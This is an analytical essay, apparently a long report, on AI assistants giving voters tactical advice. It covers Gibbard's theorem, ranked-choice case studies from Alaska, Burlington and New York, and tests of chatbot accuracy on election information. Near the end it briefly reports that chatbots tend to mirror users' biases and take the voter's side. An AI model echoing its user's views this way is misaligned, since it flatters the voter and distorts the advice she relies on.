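Cranor and Cytron (1996), in *Towards an Information-Neutral Voting Scheme*, propose "declared-strategy voting", in which people submit their preferences and the election system's own computer works out a tactical vote for each of them. They wanted people who know nothing about the polls or decision theory to be able to vote as effectively as those who do.

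*Declared-Strategy Voting*, Cranor's introduction to the idea, uses the example of Ross Perot, an independent candidate for US president in 1992. Perot's supporters could vote for him and probably waste their votes, or vote for a second choice and hide how much support he had. Under declared-strategy voting, they would rate every candidate honestly on a numerical scale, and a program would vote on their behalf. It would vote for Perot if he had a decent chance. If he didn't, it might vote for another candidate they had rated highly.

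In one version, the program first assumes that everyone votes for their favourite. It uses the result to estimate how likely each pair of candidates is to tie, then picks the vote that helps each person most, given her ratings. Because the new votes change these estimates, it repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

Cranor and Cytron work through an election in which three candidates start with 48, 24 and 28 per cent. After one round of tactical adjustment the shares are 62, 12 and 26, and after another they are 62, 0 and 38. Some voters then return to their favourite, the third candidate, who wins by 52 to 48. The first candidate leads until the last round, so a program that stopped early would have elected that candidate instead.

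The result also depends on how much uncertainty the program is set to assume in its forecast. With this set at 0.01, the third candidate wins if everyone gives honest ratings. But some supporters of the first candidate can make their favourite win by pretending to like the second slightly more than the first, with ratings of 9, 10 and 0. If opponents expect this and submit false ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the third candidate still wins.

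Choosing the number at random after people have submitted their ratings would make such tricks harder to plan, but the winner would then depend partly on chance. Cranor and Cytron concluded that the system is "somewhat manipulable". They thought further progress would require the program to find these more sophisticated strategies for voters, and left open whether it always could.

### Misleading the assistant

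Gibbard's theorem limits what any such improvement could achieve. We can treat what people tell their assistants as the ballots, and the assistants and the official count together as a single voting rule. If no single voter can always choose the winner, the rule involves no chance, and at least three candidates can win, then some voter, in some situation, would gain by misleading their assistant.

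For example, suppose the same 100 voters all use the same assistant under plurality. Each voter tells it her ranking. It finds the two candidates with the most first choices and casts each voter's vote for whichever of the two she prefers. If everyone is honest, the leaders are L and R. The assistant moves 16 of C's supporters to L and 14 to R, and L wins 55 to 45.

Now suppose one R supporter falsely tells the assistant that C is her favourite. The leaders become L with 39 and C with 31, so the assistant advises R's other 30 supporters to vote for C, and C wins by 61 to 39. With three candidates, plurality voting with this assistant elects the same winner as ranked-choice voting, so the same lie helps her under both, though here she tells it to the assistant instead of on her ballot.

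A voter can gain by misleading an assistant for one of two reasons. The assistant may pick the wrong ballot, perhaps because its forecast is bad. Or what the voter says may change how other people vote, as when one false statement moved 30 votes from R to C. If neither applies, honesty is best, because the assistant is already choosing the ballot that best serves the preferences she gave it.

A voter who thinks her assistant has misread the polls can ignore its advice, as long as she still fills in her own ballot. It is harder to stop users from influencing other people's votes, because this happens whenever an assistant uses what some users say to advise others.

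Random answers wouldn't solve the problem either. Chatbots often respond differently to the same question, so the combined rule may involve chance, a case covered by Gibbard's 1977 theorem. Some voter could still gain from a false ranking unless the whole system amounted to a random mixture of rules that depend on only one voter and rules that let only two candidates win. Ordinary variation between chatbot answers doesn't produce such a mixture.

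For some decisions, an assistant can be designed so that nobody gains by misleading it. LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, consider a group choosing a number between 0 and 100, where each person wants the result to be as close as possible to her own ideal. Suppose three people have ideals of 25, 40 and 70. Averaging their honest answers gives 45, but the person who wants 70 can raise the average to 55 by claiming to want 100.

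A declared-strategy program makes such exaggerations for everyone. It enters 0 for the first person, 20 for the second and 100 for the third. The average is 40, and none of them could bring it closer to their ideal by entering a different number. LeGrand proved that nobody can gain by giving this program a false ideal. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the preferences are single-peaked. The program might work for setting a budget, but preferences aren't single-peaked in most elections with several candidates.

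Even where the theorem applies, lying may be unwise. The theorem shows that a lie would help a voter in some situation, but she may have no way of knowing whether she is in it. Conitzer and Walsh describe a result called the revelation principle, which gives designers of assistants some hope. Roughly, if a system works well when everyone votes strategically, another system can produce the same results from people's stated preferences, and honesty is then each person's best choice on average, provided the others are honest too.

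The Californian voters who asked Claude for advice had little reason to mislead it. They filled in their own ballots, and nothing suggests that what they said about their favourites was passed on to anyone else's chatbot. That would change if an AI company used its customers' conversations to estimate each candidate's support and gave the estimates to other voters. Supporters of a third-placed candidate would then have a reason to overstate that candidate's support, since a higher estimate might keep other people from switching to someone else.

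## What ranked-choice elections show

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that ranked-choice voting must sometimes reward an insincere ballot, but not how often this happens in real elections or how much voters gain. Researchers can study these questions by surveying voters about their preferences. They can also take the anonymised ballot records that many American cities and states publish, change some of the ballots, and run the count again.

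### More chances, smaller gains

Andrew Eggers, who co-wrote the study of tactical voting in Britain, has also compared plurality with ranked-choice voting. *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* (Eggers and Nowacki, 2024) summarises this work, which used the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys. For each person under each rule, the researchers compared the expected result of the best possible ballot with that of a sincere one. They assumed that voters had an uncertain forecast, and varied both its precision and how much everyone else voted tactically.

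When forecasts were fairly precise and few other people voted tactically, the average gain from tactical voting was about five times as high under plurality as under ranked-choice voting. The gap widened as forecasts became less precise and as more other people voted tactically.

However, when forecasts were precise and everyone else was sincere, more voters could gain by voting tactically under ranked-choice voting than under plurality, and with some sets of preferences, many more could. Since the average gain was much smaller under ranked-choice voting, each of these voters must have gained very little.

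An assistant that follows the polls closely would give voters more precise forecasts, so under ranked-choice voting it would find more people who could gain from an insincere ballot. The voter from the previous section rates R at 10, C at 6 and L at 0, and should rank C first only if R's chance against L is below 60 per cent. Without good polls, she puts that chance at 65 per cent and votes sincerely. Suppose an assistant could tell her whether R's chance in her race is 40 per cent or 90 per cent. If the two kinds of race are equally common, she should rank C first in half of them. In those races, if her ballot decides who reaches the last round, ranking C first gains her an expected 2 points, because C's certain win is worth 6 and R's 40 per cent chance is worth 4.

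If the assistant reports 40 per cent when the true figure is 90, she gives up 9 points to gain 6. A bad forecast hurts her more than a good one helps, so an assistant should suggest an insincere ranking only when the polling behind it is solid. Eggers and Nowacki also found that these opportunities tend to disappear as more people vote tactically, so advice that works for one user may not work if a thousand follow it.

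Baltz (2023), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, seems to disagree, but Eggers and Nowacki are the better guide for tactical advice because they measure what a voter gains by being insincere. Baltz calculated the chance that one ballot changes the winner under ranked-choice voting with any number of candidates, found it very similar to the chance under plurality, and concluded that neither rule gives voters more reason to be tactical. But the calculation compares voting with staying at home, so it shows only how likely a vote is to matter, and a sincere vote can change the winner too. Baltz also treats the candidates' totals in one round as unrelated to their totals in the next, and concedes that this is not entirely reasonable.

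### How often ballots could have changed the winner

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) analyzes the ballots from 182 single-winner elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Graham-Squire and McCune used a program to search for groups of ballots that would have changed the winner if the voters had filled them in differently.

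| What happened, or could have | Elections | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 | 1.1 |
| Removing losing candidates would change the winner | 3 | 1.6 |
| The winner could have lost by moving up some ballots | 3 | 1.6 |
| A loser could have won by moving down some ballots | 2 | 1.1 |
| Some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or not voting | 1 | 0.5 |
| Some voters could have gained by compromising | 7 | 3.8 |

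These rates would be even lower if they included the hundred or more ranked-choice elections that a candidate won on first choices. But the program may not find every case, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Later work has not changed these findings much. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 421 elections, 419 of which had a Condorcet winner. Its failure rates for ranked-choice voting match Graham-Squire and McCune's to the decimal, so they are probably the same figures and not a second measurement.

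The averages include many races that were never close, but voters are more likely to ask for tactical advice when a race is close. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites an estimate that in 33 per cent of extremely close elections, ranking a candidate higher could hurt that candidate. An assistant asked about a tight three-way race would be using the wrong number if it quoted 1.6 per cent.

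Even a near tie doesn't guarantee that tactical voting could change the result, though. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) describes a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate in which Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first choices, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Giessel easily beat Holland in the last round and would also have beaten Cacy, so the only way to stop her was to make her finish last in the first round. For that, Holland and Cacy would each have needed more than 5,653 votes, but they had only 11,056 between them, which was too few however their supporters divided their votes.

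### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held a special election for its only seat in the US House after the sitting congressman died. The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. By Graham-Squire and McCune's count, 75,799 voters ranked Peltola first, 58,974 Palin and 53,810 Begich, so Begich was eliminated. Of Begich's ballots, 27,070 moved to Palin, 15,478 moved to Peltola, and 11,262 ranked neither. Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044.

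Begich was the Condorcet winner. The ballots put Begich ahead of Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458 and ahead of Palin by 101,229 to 63,621.

The 34,078 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last could have got a result they preferred by voting differently. If 2,583 of them, about one in thirteen, had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated with 56,391 votes to Begich's 56,393, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 8,430 votes. Begich would also have won if 5,165 of them had stayed at home, because Palin would have finished last.

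Graham-Squire and McCune think this is the only election in their collection in which voters might have realized they should compromise. There were just three candidates, Palin was a divisive national figure, and Peltola was a moderate, so Palin's supporters could probably have foreseen that she would lose to Peltola.

Arithmetic shows that a poll of 1,000 of the people who voted, chosen perfectly at random and each giving a full ranking, would have wrongly put Begich ahead of Palin on first choices about one time in eight. Palin's actual lead was 2.7 points. Nearly one time in five, the poll would also have wrongly shown Palin beating Peltola. But it would almost always have shown that Begich did better against Peltola than Palin did, because the gap between the two match-ups was more than seven points.

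A Palin supporter most needed that last comparison, which a poll of first choices alone would not have shown. Suppose she had concluded from a fuller poll that Palin had a one-in-three chance against Peltola and Begich a three-in-four chance. If she rated Palin at 10 and Peltola at 0, she should have ranked Begich first if she rated him above about 4.4. Real polls have larger errors than a perfect sample, so an assistant would have had to give her those chances with some caution.

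The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who won less than 2 per cent of the vote. Voters now had the August result, a better guide than any poll, but Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as a sign that few people reacted tactically. Some may have done so without it showing in the totals, since turnout rose and voters may have switched in both directions.

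The tactic that would have worked in August would have failed in November, because Peltola had gained enough support by then to beat Begich too. A voter who followed advice based on the August ballots would have given up their first choice without changing who won.

### Burlington, 2009

The mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. With three candidates left, Kurt Wright, a Republican, had 3,297 votes, Bob Kiss, a Progressive, had 2,982, and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, 1,332 of his ballots went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, and Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064. Montroll would have won head-to-head against either of them, beating Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

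This time, the voters who stood to gain were the 1,513 who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss last. If 372 of them had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have finished one vote behind Montroll and been eliminated, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 590 votes. That is far fewer voters than in Alaska, but a larger share of those who stood to gain, a quarter compared with a thirteenth in Alaska.

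It was also harder to foresee. Wright was leading, so his supporters would have had to abandon him because they expected him to lose the last round, which he lost by only 250 votes. A random sample of 500 voters would have shown him beating Kiss about one time in four, and a Wright supporter who saw such a poll would have had good reason to vote sincerely. Burlington repealed ranked-choice voting after the election.

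### When too many people join in

In Alaska and Burlington, the compromise would still have worked if more voters than necessary had joined in, but in some elections, extra participants can make it fail. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the last three candidates were Bunney with 118,690 votes, McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with 77,417. McCarthy won after Goings was eliminated.

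In one election, 27,661 voters ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy last. They could have elected Goings if at least 14,792 of them had ranked Goings first, because McCarthy would then have dropped out. But if more than about 26,480 had done so, Bunney would have dropped out instead and McCarthy would have won. The tactic would therefore have failed if an assistant had recommended it to all 27,661 and they had all followed the advice.

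In San Francisco's 2020 race for the District 7 seat on the Board of Supervisors, the final three candidates were Engardio with 14,119 votes, Melgar with 11,652 and Nguyen with 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, 797 votes behind Melgar, who then beat Engardio. Engardio's supporters would have preferred that he face Nguyen, whom he could have beaten.

A push-over would have worked only if 798 to 802 of the 3,316 voters who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar last had put Nguyen first instead. Melgar would then have been eliminated, and Engardio would have narrowly beaten Nguyen. If fewer had switched, Melgar would still have won. If more had switched, Engardio would have lost so many votes that Nguyen would have won. No poll is precise enough to let a group of voters aim for that range.

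These voters would still have been better off with Nguyen than with Melgar, so overshooting would have hurt them only if more than 2,466 had switched, because Melgar would then have won again. The race therefore also meets Graham-Squire and McCune's definition of a case where compromising could have helped. They don't list it among their seven cases, which suggests that the 3.8 per cent figure is slightly too low.

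### Added votes and changed votes

Campaigns usually try to win by getting more of their supporters to vote. In *Simpler Than You Think*, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2026) studied 110 contests: 54 in New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries, 52 in Alaska in 2024 and four for Portland's city council that year. For each candidate within reach of winning, they calculated the smallest number of new ballots needed to win, and checked whether those ballots should all go to the candidate or partly to a rival.

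When new ballots numbered less than 20 per cent of the votes cast, a candidate's best strategy was always to add first-choice votes for themselves. Above that level, 11 of the New York races had at least one candidate who would have done better by giving some of the new votes to a rival. In council District 23, one candidate needed 27.0 per cent more votes if they kept them all, but only 20.3 per cent more if 2.2 points of that total went to a particular rival. In Alaska, the researchers found no such case even when they let the number of ballots double.

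The search could not extend to 20 per cent in every race. The calculation became too slow at 8.5 per cent in the largest New York contests, and in Portland, which elects three members per district, the limits ranged from 4.7 to about 12.4 per cent. Still, few campaigns could hope to add votes beyond these limits.

The study tests whether new ballots should support a rival. It doesn't test whether people already voting would gain by ranking candidates insincerely, and the two questions can have different answers. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Begich would have needed at least 5,165 added ballots to win, all ranking him first. In the study, that would count as straightforward support for oneself. But Begich would also have won if 2,583 Palin supporters had switched to ranking him first, and each of them would have been voting tactically. A campaign that asks for first-choice votes may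 therefore be asking some voters to compromise.

The San Francisco race shows the difference in the other direction. Deshpande and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 study that Engardio needed 2,192 more first choices to win, but that 798 more for Nguyen would also have made him win. Those 798 votes are only about 2 per cent of the ballots cast, so the 20 per cent finding describes the contests in New York, Alaska and Portland and isn't a general law. The plan is also much safer with new ballots than with switched ones, because new ballots take no votes from Engardio. Anything from 798 to 1,605 new votes for Nguyen would have worked, compared with 798 to 802 switched ones.

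The Republican primary poll in the same 2024 study surveyed 801 people in September 2023. Every candidate's best strategy for winning outright was again to add votes for themselves. Ron DeSantis needed 12.9 per cent more to overtake Donald Trump, Vivek Ramaswamy 17.8 per cent and Nikki Haley 24.8 per cent.

Boosting a rival helped only candidates who wanted to finish second. Haley finished second after transfers, despite being fifth on first choices. Ramaswamy could have taken second place from her with 1.25 per cent more votes, all of them for Chris Christie, because keeping Christie in the count for longer would have stopped his votes from helping Haley. The smallest addition that would have put DeSantis second was 2 per cent for Christie and 0.87 per cent for himself.

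But 1.25 per cent of 801 respondents is ten people, far too few for a campaign to rely on, and the researchers warn that the plan could have helped another candidate win. They proved that when the polls are uncertain, the only such strategy guaranteed not to backfire is for a candidate to add first-choice votes for themselves. If a voter asks an assistant about helping her favourite by supporting someone else, the assistant should warn her that this could also backfire.

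### Short ballots

Voters lose influence under ranked-choice voting much more often by ranking too few candidates than by failing to vote tactically. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner's total in the last round was less than half of all ballots cast, because many ballots ranked neither finalist. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections where the rules didn't let voters rank every candidate, and in 38 of the 110 where they did. In one San Francisco race in 2010, the winner finished with 24.3 per cent of all ballots cast.

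A missing ranking may be sincere, since some voters don't care which finalist wins. But when voters do have a preference, leaving it off the ballot can change the result of a close race. Palin lost to Peltola by 5,233 votes in August 2022, and 11,262 of Begich's voters had ranked neither of them. If just under half of those voters had preferred Palin and ranked her second, while the rest still ranked neither, Palin would have won without anyone voting insincerely.

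In the 2026 study, Deshpande and colleagues estimated how often fuller ballots would have changed the result. They filled in the missing rankings by several methods, including copying the rankings of voters with the same favourite. In 107 of the 110 contests, the winner was very unlikely to change.

New York's 2021 mayoral primary was one of the exceptions. Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes in the last round, after more than 140,000 ballots had dropped out of the count. If those voters had ranked the finalists as others with the same favourite did, Garcia would probably have won. Voters could rank up to five candidates, but enough of these voters had left spaces empty that the limit wasn't to blame.

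The result depends on a guess about people who may have had no preference between Adams and Garcia. But it suggests that an assistant will usually help a ranked-choice voter more by asking "If your favourites all lose, whom would you want to win?" than by looking for an insincere ballot. The voter can answer without a forecast unless the ballot has too few spaces for every candidate she has a view about.

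### Pacts and "don't rank" appeals

Candidates have their own reasons to care about second choices. In New York City, five candidates for a council seat in Upper Manhattan endorsed one another. In a separate race, two candidates in Harlem asked voters to rank them both to push out a third.

Such pacts make sense mainly because nobody knows which partner will be eliminated first. Votes move only from the partner who is eliminated to the one who remains. Deshpande and colleagues (2024) showed that if the votes were known in advance, a pact that affects only lower rankings could not benefit both partners. When the result is uncertain, either partner might survive, so both can expect to gain.

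The best-known example came in New York's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025. Zohran Mamdani, a state assembly member, and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, endorsed each other less than two weeks before the vote and asked their supporters to rank the other second. Opponents of the former governor Andrew Cuomo also urged people to leave Cuomo off their ballots. Mamdani led Cuomo by about 44 per cent to 36 on first choices and won the last round by 56 to 44. Since Mamdani was well ahead on first choices, the pact may have widened his win without deciding it.

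The two appeals carry different risks for voters. A Lander supporter could rank Mamdani second without hurting Lander, and her ballot was sincere if she preferred Mamdani to the remaining candidates. Leaving Cuomo off the ballot was harmless for a voter who liked him least, but a voter who liked Mamdani even less and ranked neither gave up her say in the last round. A voter who wanted to stop Cuomo also had to rank at least one candidate who could reach the last round against him.

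An assistant could explain all this without taking a side. It would need to ask the voter how she ranks the likely finalists, because an appeal that suits most of a candidate's supporters can still be wrong for her.

Ogren (2023) used simulations in *Candidate Incentive Distributions* to study how much candidates gain by appealing to different voters. In the simulations, ranked-choice voting gave candidates reason to appeal to a wider range of voters than plurality did, but their own base still mattered far more than voters in opposing factions.

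### Alaska since 2022

Alaska's candidates have adapted to the system at least as visibly as its voters. Four candidates advance from the state's open primary to a ranked-choice general election. After the 2024 House primary, Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican who had finished third, withdrew. That left Begich as the only Republican on the November ballot, and he beat Peltola. Republicans avoided a repeat of their August 2022 loss without asking any voter to rank a second choice above a favourite.

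In 2026 several Republicans stayed in Alaska's race for governor and asked one another's supporters for lower rankings. Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson told voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT" (the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins). Begich and the outgoing governor, Mike Dunleavy, urged Republicans to "rank the red". *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 67 per cent of people who put a Republican first also ranked a second choice, compared with 25 per cent of those who put Kreiss-Tomkins first.

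Huang, who writes for FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, calls the Republican message particularly effective, but the figures are weak evidence for that. Huang notes that Kreiss-Tomkins was the only Democrat and a front-runner, so his supporters had less reason to rank anyone else. In August 2022, about 71 per cent of people who put Begich or Palin first ranked a second choice, slightly more than the 2026 figure, though the office and the field of candidates were different.

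The message made no difference to the result, because Kreiss-Tomkins won with 51.0 per cent of first choices. In FairVote's unofficial count of how later rounds would have gone, Kreiss-Tomkins beat the leading Republican, Bernadette Wilson, by 57.4 per cent to 42.6 per cent. About 7 per cent of Taylor's and Bronson's voters had ranked Kreiss-Tomkins, the Democrat, above Wilson, so the appeal to party loyalty went against some voters' preferences.

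Rankings narrowed Begich's lead in the House race. He led Bill Hill, an independent, by 47.5 per cent to 41.7 on first choices and won the last round by 51.35 to 48.65. Of the people who put a minor candidate first, 57 per cent ranked at least one other candidate. The other 43 per cent, about 13,000 people, ranked no one else, so their ballots did not count in the last round.

In the Senate race, voters found two Dan Sullivans on the ballot, the Republican senator and a retired teacher. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, describes a New York Times report that operatives aligned with Peltola, the Democratic candidate, had helped recruit candidates who would weaken the senator. Peltola denied involvement, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate. According to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election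 results* (2026), state and federal investigations followed, and the Beacon had not independently verified the Times' report.

Under plurality voting, a vote cast by mistake for a candidate's namesake can't help the intended candidate. Under ranked-choice voting, people who mistakenly ranked the teacher first could still help the senator if they ranked him second, but not if they ranked only the teacher. Peltola won with 50.14 per cent of first choices, so there were no later rounds. In FairVote's unofficial count, 34 per cent of the teacher's ballots would eventually have gone to Peltola and 23 per cent to the senator. Those figures don't measure how many people had confused the two men. A voter who asked an assistant about this race needed to know which Sullivan was which before getting any advice on tactics.

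Opponents of Alaska's voting system argued that its rules invite manoeuvring, citing as proof long-shot candidates who advanced and stronger ones who withdrew. In November 2026 Alaskans rejected a proposal to repeal the system by 54 per cent to 46, after defeating a similar proposal in 2024 by only 743 votes out of more than 320,000. The 2026 measure would also have ended the open primary and repealed rules on disclosing political donations, so the result doesn't measure support for ranked ballots alone.

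## Whether assistants can get tactical advice right

An assistant advising a Palin supporter on whether to rank Begich first would have to know how Alaska counts ballots and which candidates are on them. It would also have to find out how strongly she prefers each candidate to the others, forecast how everyone else will vote, and work out which ballot serves her best. A serious mistake at any of these steps can spoil the advice. Most people fail at the last step, which is now the easiest for a machine.

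### Rules, candidates and districts

Chatbots seem to explain voting rules better than they list candidates. In the BBC's Welsh test, all the chatbots described the Senedd's new voting system correctly. But Copilot placed a town in the wrong constituency, and ChatGPT and Meta AI named candidates who didn't match the local lists. Gemini's suggestions for one constituency included Hefin David, a Senedd member who had died in 2025. The BBC did not report an error rate.

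Two American studies do give accuracy rates. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested the default free models of six companies in June 2026. Each model answered 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and analysts compared the answers with official sources. In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, 16 per cent were essentially correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for Election Day.

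OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 per cent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 per cent. The overall figure fell from 71 to 55 per cent in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states where rules had changed or were in dispute, so the average American voter probably gets somewhat better answers.

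The other study is much larger. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers that a contractor collected from seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The questions came from popular Google searches and concerned 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

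McQue covered this study for NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and that four of them gave lists of candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Still, ChatGPT did much better than Claude in both American studies, although the researchers used different questions and counted errors differently.

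Few of these mistakes concern tactics. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose her chance to vote, but the deadline doesn't affect whether she should vote for someone other than her favourite. The most serious error for tactical advice is identifying the wrong race for her, because every poll and list of candidates is then for an election she can't vote in.

In a test for The Washington Post, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides covering an address in every American county and received more than 3,000. The chatbots named no congressional district in 48 per cent of the guides, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22 per cent of the time. Only about four guides in ten therefore identified the right House race. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*,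 calls the 48 per cent an error rate, but leaving the district out does less harm than getting it wrong.

Some of the errors came from other websites. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, repeating an error from a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with Democracy Works didn't prevent serious errors.

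Answers have probably improved since 2024, when testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the AI models' answers inaccurate, though the questions were different. Voters can also avoid the worst problem, which is that the assistant has to work out which races they can vote in, by giving it a copy of their ballot. Robert Siebelink and Mia Taylor, the Californians who consulted Claude, both did this.

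### What the voter wants

The assistant also needs to know how the voter feels about the candidates, but people tell chatbots very little. The BBC invented a lorry driver who told chatbots her job, her housing and two worries, and different chatbots suggested parties with little in common. More detail doesn't guarantee a good match. In the Hungarian test, ChatGPT failed to match a profile with the party whose positions it copied.

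Matching requires only the order of a voter's preferences, but tactical advice under plurality also requires their strength. In the earlier three-way race, a Cole supporter should switch to Birch if she rates Birch above about 4 on a scale where Cole is 10 and Ash is 0. Many people couldn't say whether their second choice is a 3 or a 5. An assistant could instead ask, "Would you rather have Birch for certain, or toss a coin between Cole and Ash?" If she chooses Birch, she rates Birch above 5. Two or three such questions would usually establish whether her rating is above the threshold for switching.

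None of the tests above checked whether chatbots ask anything like this. David Rand, who studies AI and persuasion at Cornell, described a related weakness in the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. He said chatbots tend to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Rand had used AI for a school board election, uploading an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asking who best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely endorsed the reasoning behind his choices. This is encouraging, but it is only one expert's experience.

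A chatbot that tends to echo its user's views may identify what she wants accurately but misjudge whether her candidate can win. It is safer for the assistant to make the forecast separately, before she says whom she supports.

### Finding the best ballot

Once the preferences and the other votes are known, the best ballot can be calculated, but most people are bad at this under ranked-choice voting. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, ran a laboratory experiment that isolated this calculation. Each participant cast one of four ballots after seeing the other three, which were cast by a computer, so they didn't have to predict how others would vote. They earned the most if candidate A won, less if B won and still less if C won. Some elections had a fourth candidate, D, whom they liked least. Everyone had to pass a test on the rules before voting.

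The researchers used six sets of computer ballots, all chosen so that the participant's vote mattered. Participants voted on each set twice in a row, learning the result each time. They did this under ranked-choice voting and under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them.

For the three sets with three candidates, the table shows each candidate's chance of winning under ranked-choice voting if the participant ranks them sincerely (A, B, C) and if the participant swaps the top two (B, A, C). A random draw breaks ties.

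| The other three ballots | Sincere: A, B, C | Swapped: B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| BCA, CAB, CBA | B 25%, C 75% | B 50%, C 50% |
| BAC, BAC, CAB | A 25%, B 75% | B 100% |
| BAC, CAB, CAB | A 25%, B 25%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |

In the first row, A can't win, and putting B first (a tactic called compromising) doubles B's chance of beating C. In the other two rows, the same swap eliminates A's only chance of winning.

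Participants found the best ballot less often under ranked-choice voting than under Borda, even though it was easier to find by chance. More than one ballot was often equally good under ranked-choice voting, so random rankings would have produced a best ballot about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent under Borda. Participants also earned less under ranked-choice voting, and would have earned more if they had submitted the ballots they cast under Borda.

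People did better under Borda as they gained experience and when they spent longer on a decision, but neither helped under ranked-choice voting. Good numeracy didn't help there either, though a graduate degree did.

Only a few of the ranked-choice ballots in the experiment were sincere, although campaigners for ranked-choice voting often say that people who can't work out the best tactic will vote sincerely. Participants more often used rules of thumb, especially swapping their top two candidates, which Dellis and Kröger call "lifting". Always swapping would have been right in three of the six sets, as often as always voting sincerely. But voters have to know which election they are in to tell whether swapping is right.

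An electorate of four is very different from a city's, and the experimenters left out every election in which the participant's vote didn't matter. But the result suggests that ranked-choice voting resists tactics partly because people find them hard. An assistant can remove that protection, since a short program can try every ranking in elections this small.

In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) have designed a test of whether a chatbot can find the best ballot by reasoning alone. The test has 600 small elections under five rules: plurality, Borda, ranked-choice voting, approval voting (in which voters tick every candidate they accept) and a rule that elects the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests. The language model is given its own preferences, everyone else's ballots and the tie-breaking order, and must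 return a ballot. A program then checks the answer by trying every possible ballot.

The full design tests four models with four kinds of prompt, for 9,600 answers. The paper sets out baselines for judging such answers but reports no results for language models, so it can't show how well they vote tactically.

Its scoring scheme is still useful because it separates two mistakes that harm voters differently. A model may miss a tactical ballot that would have helped, so the voter votes sincerely and loses an opportunity. Or it may submit an insincere ballot when no ballot could improve on the sincere one, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call a false manipulation. This second mistake is more worrying in an adviser, because the voter gives up her favourite for no benefit and may get a worse result. An assistant that can run code should avoid both mistakes in elections this small by doing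 what the oracle does.

Real voters don't see everyone else's ballots, which makes ranked-choice voting harder to exploit, even for neural networks. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote tactically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. The study covered eight voting rules and six levels of information about the other votes. With limited information, the networks learned to exploit Borda fairly easily, but ranked-choice voting was comparatively difficult for them to exploit.

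Those networks aren't chatbots, and a committee of 21 is much easier to swing than a state. But the two studies' findings are consistent. People struggled with ranked-choice voting even when they saw every ballot, whereas a program that sees every ballot has no trouble. The program's remaining obstacle is predicting how other people will vote.

### Forecasting with and without polls

AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as the best people. In September 2026, AI systems came first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring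 2025 they had led by 20.

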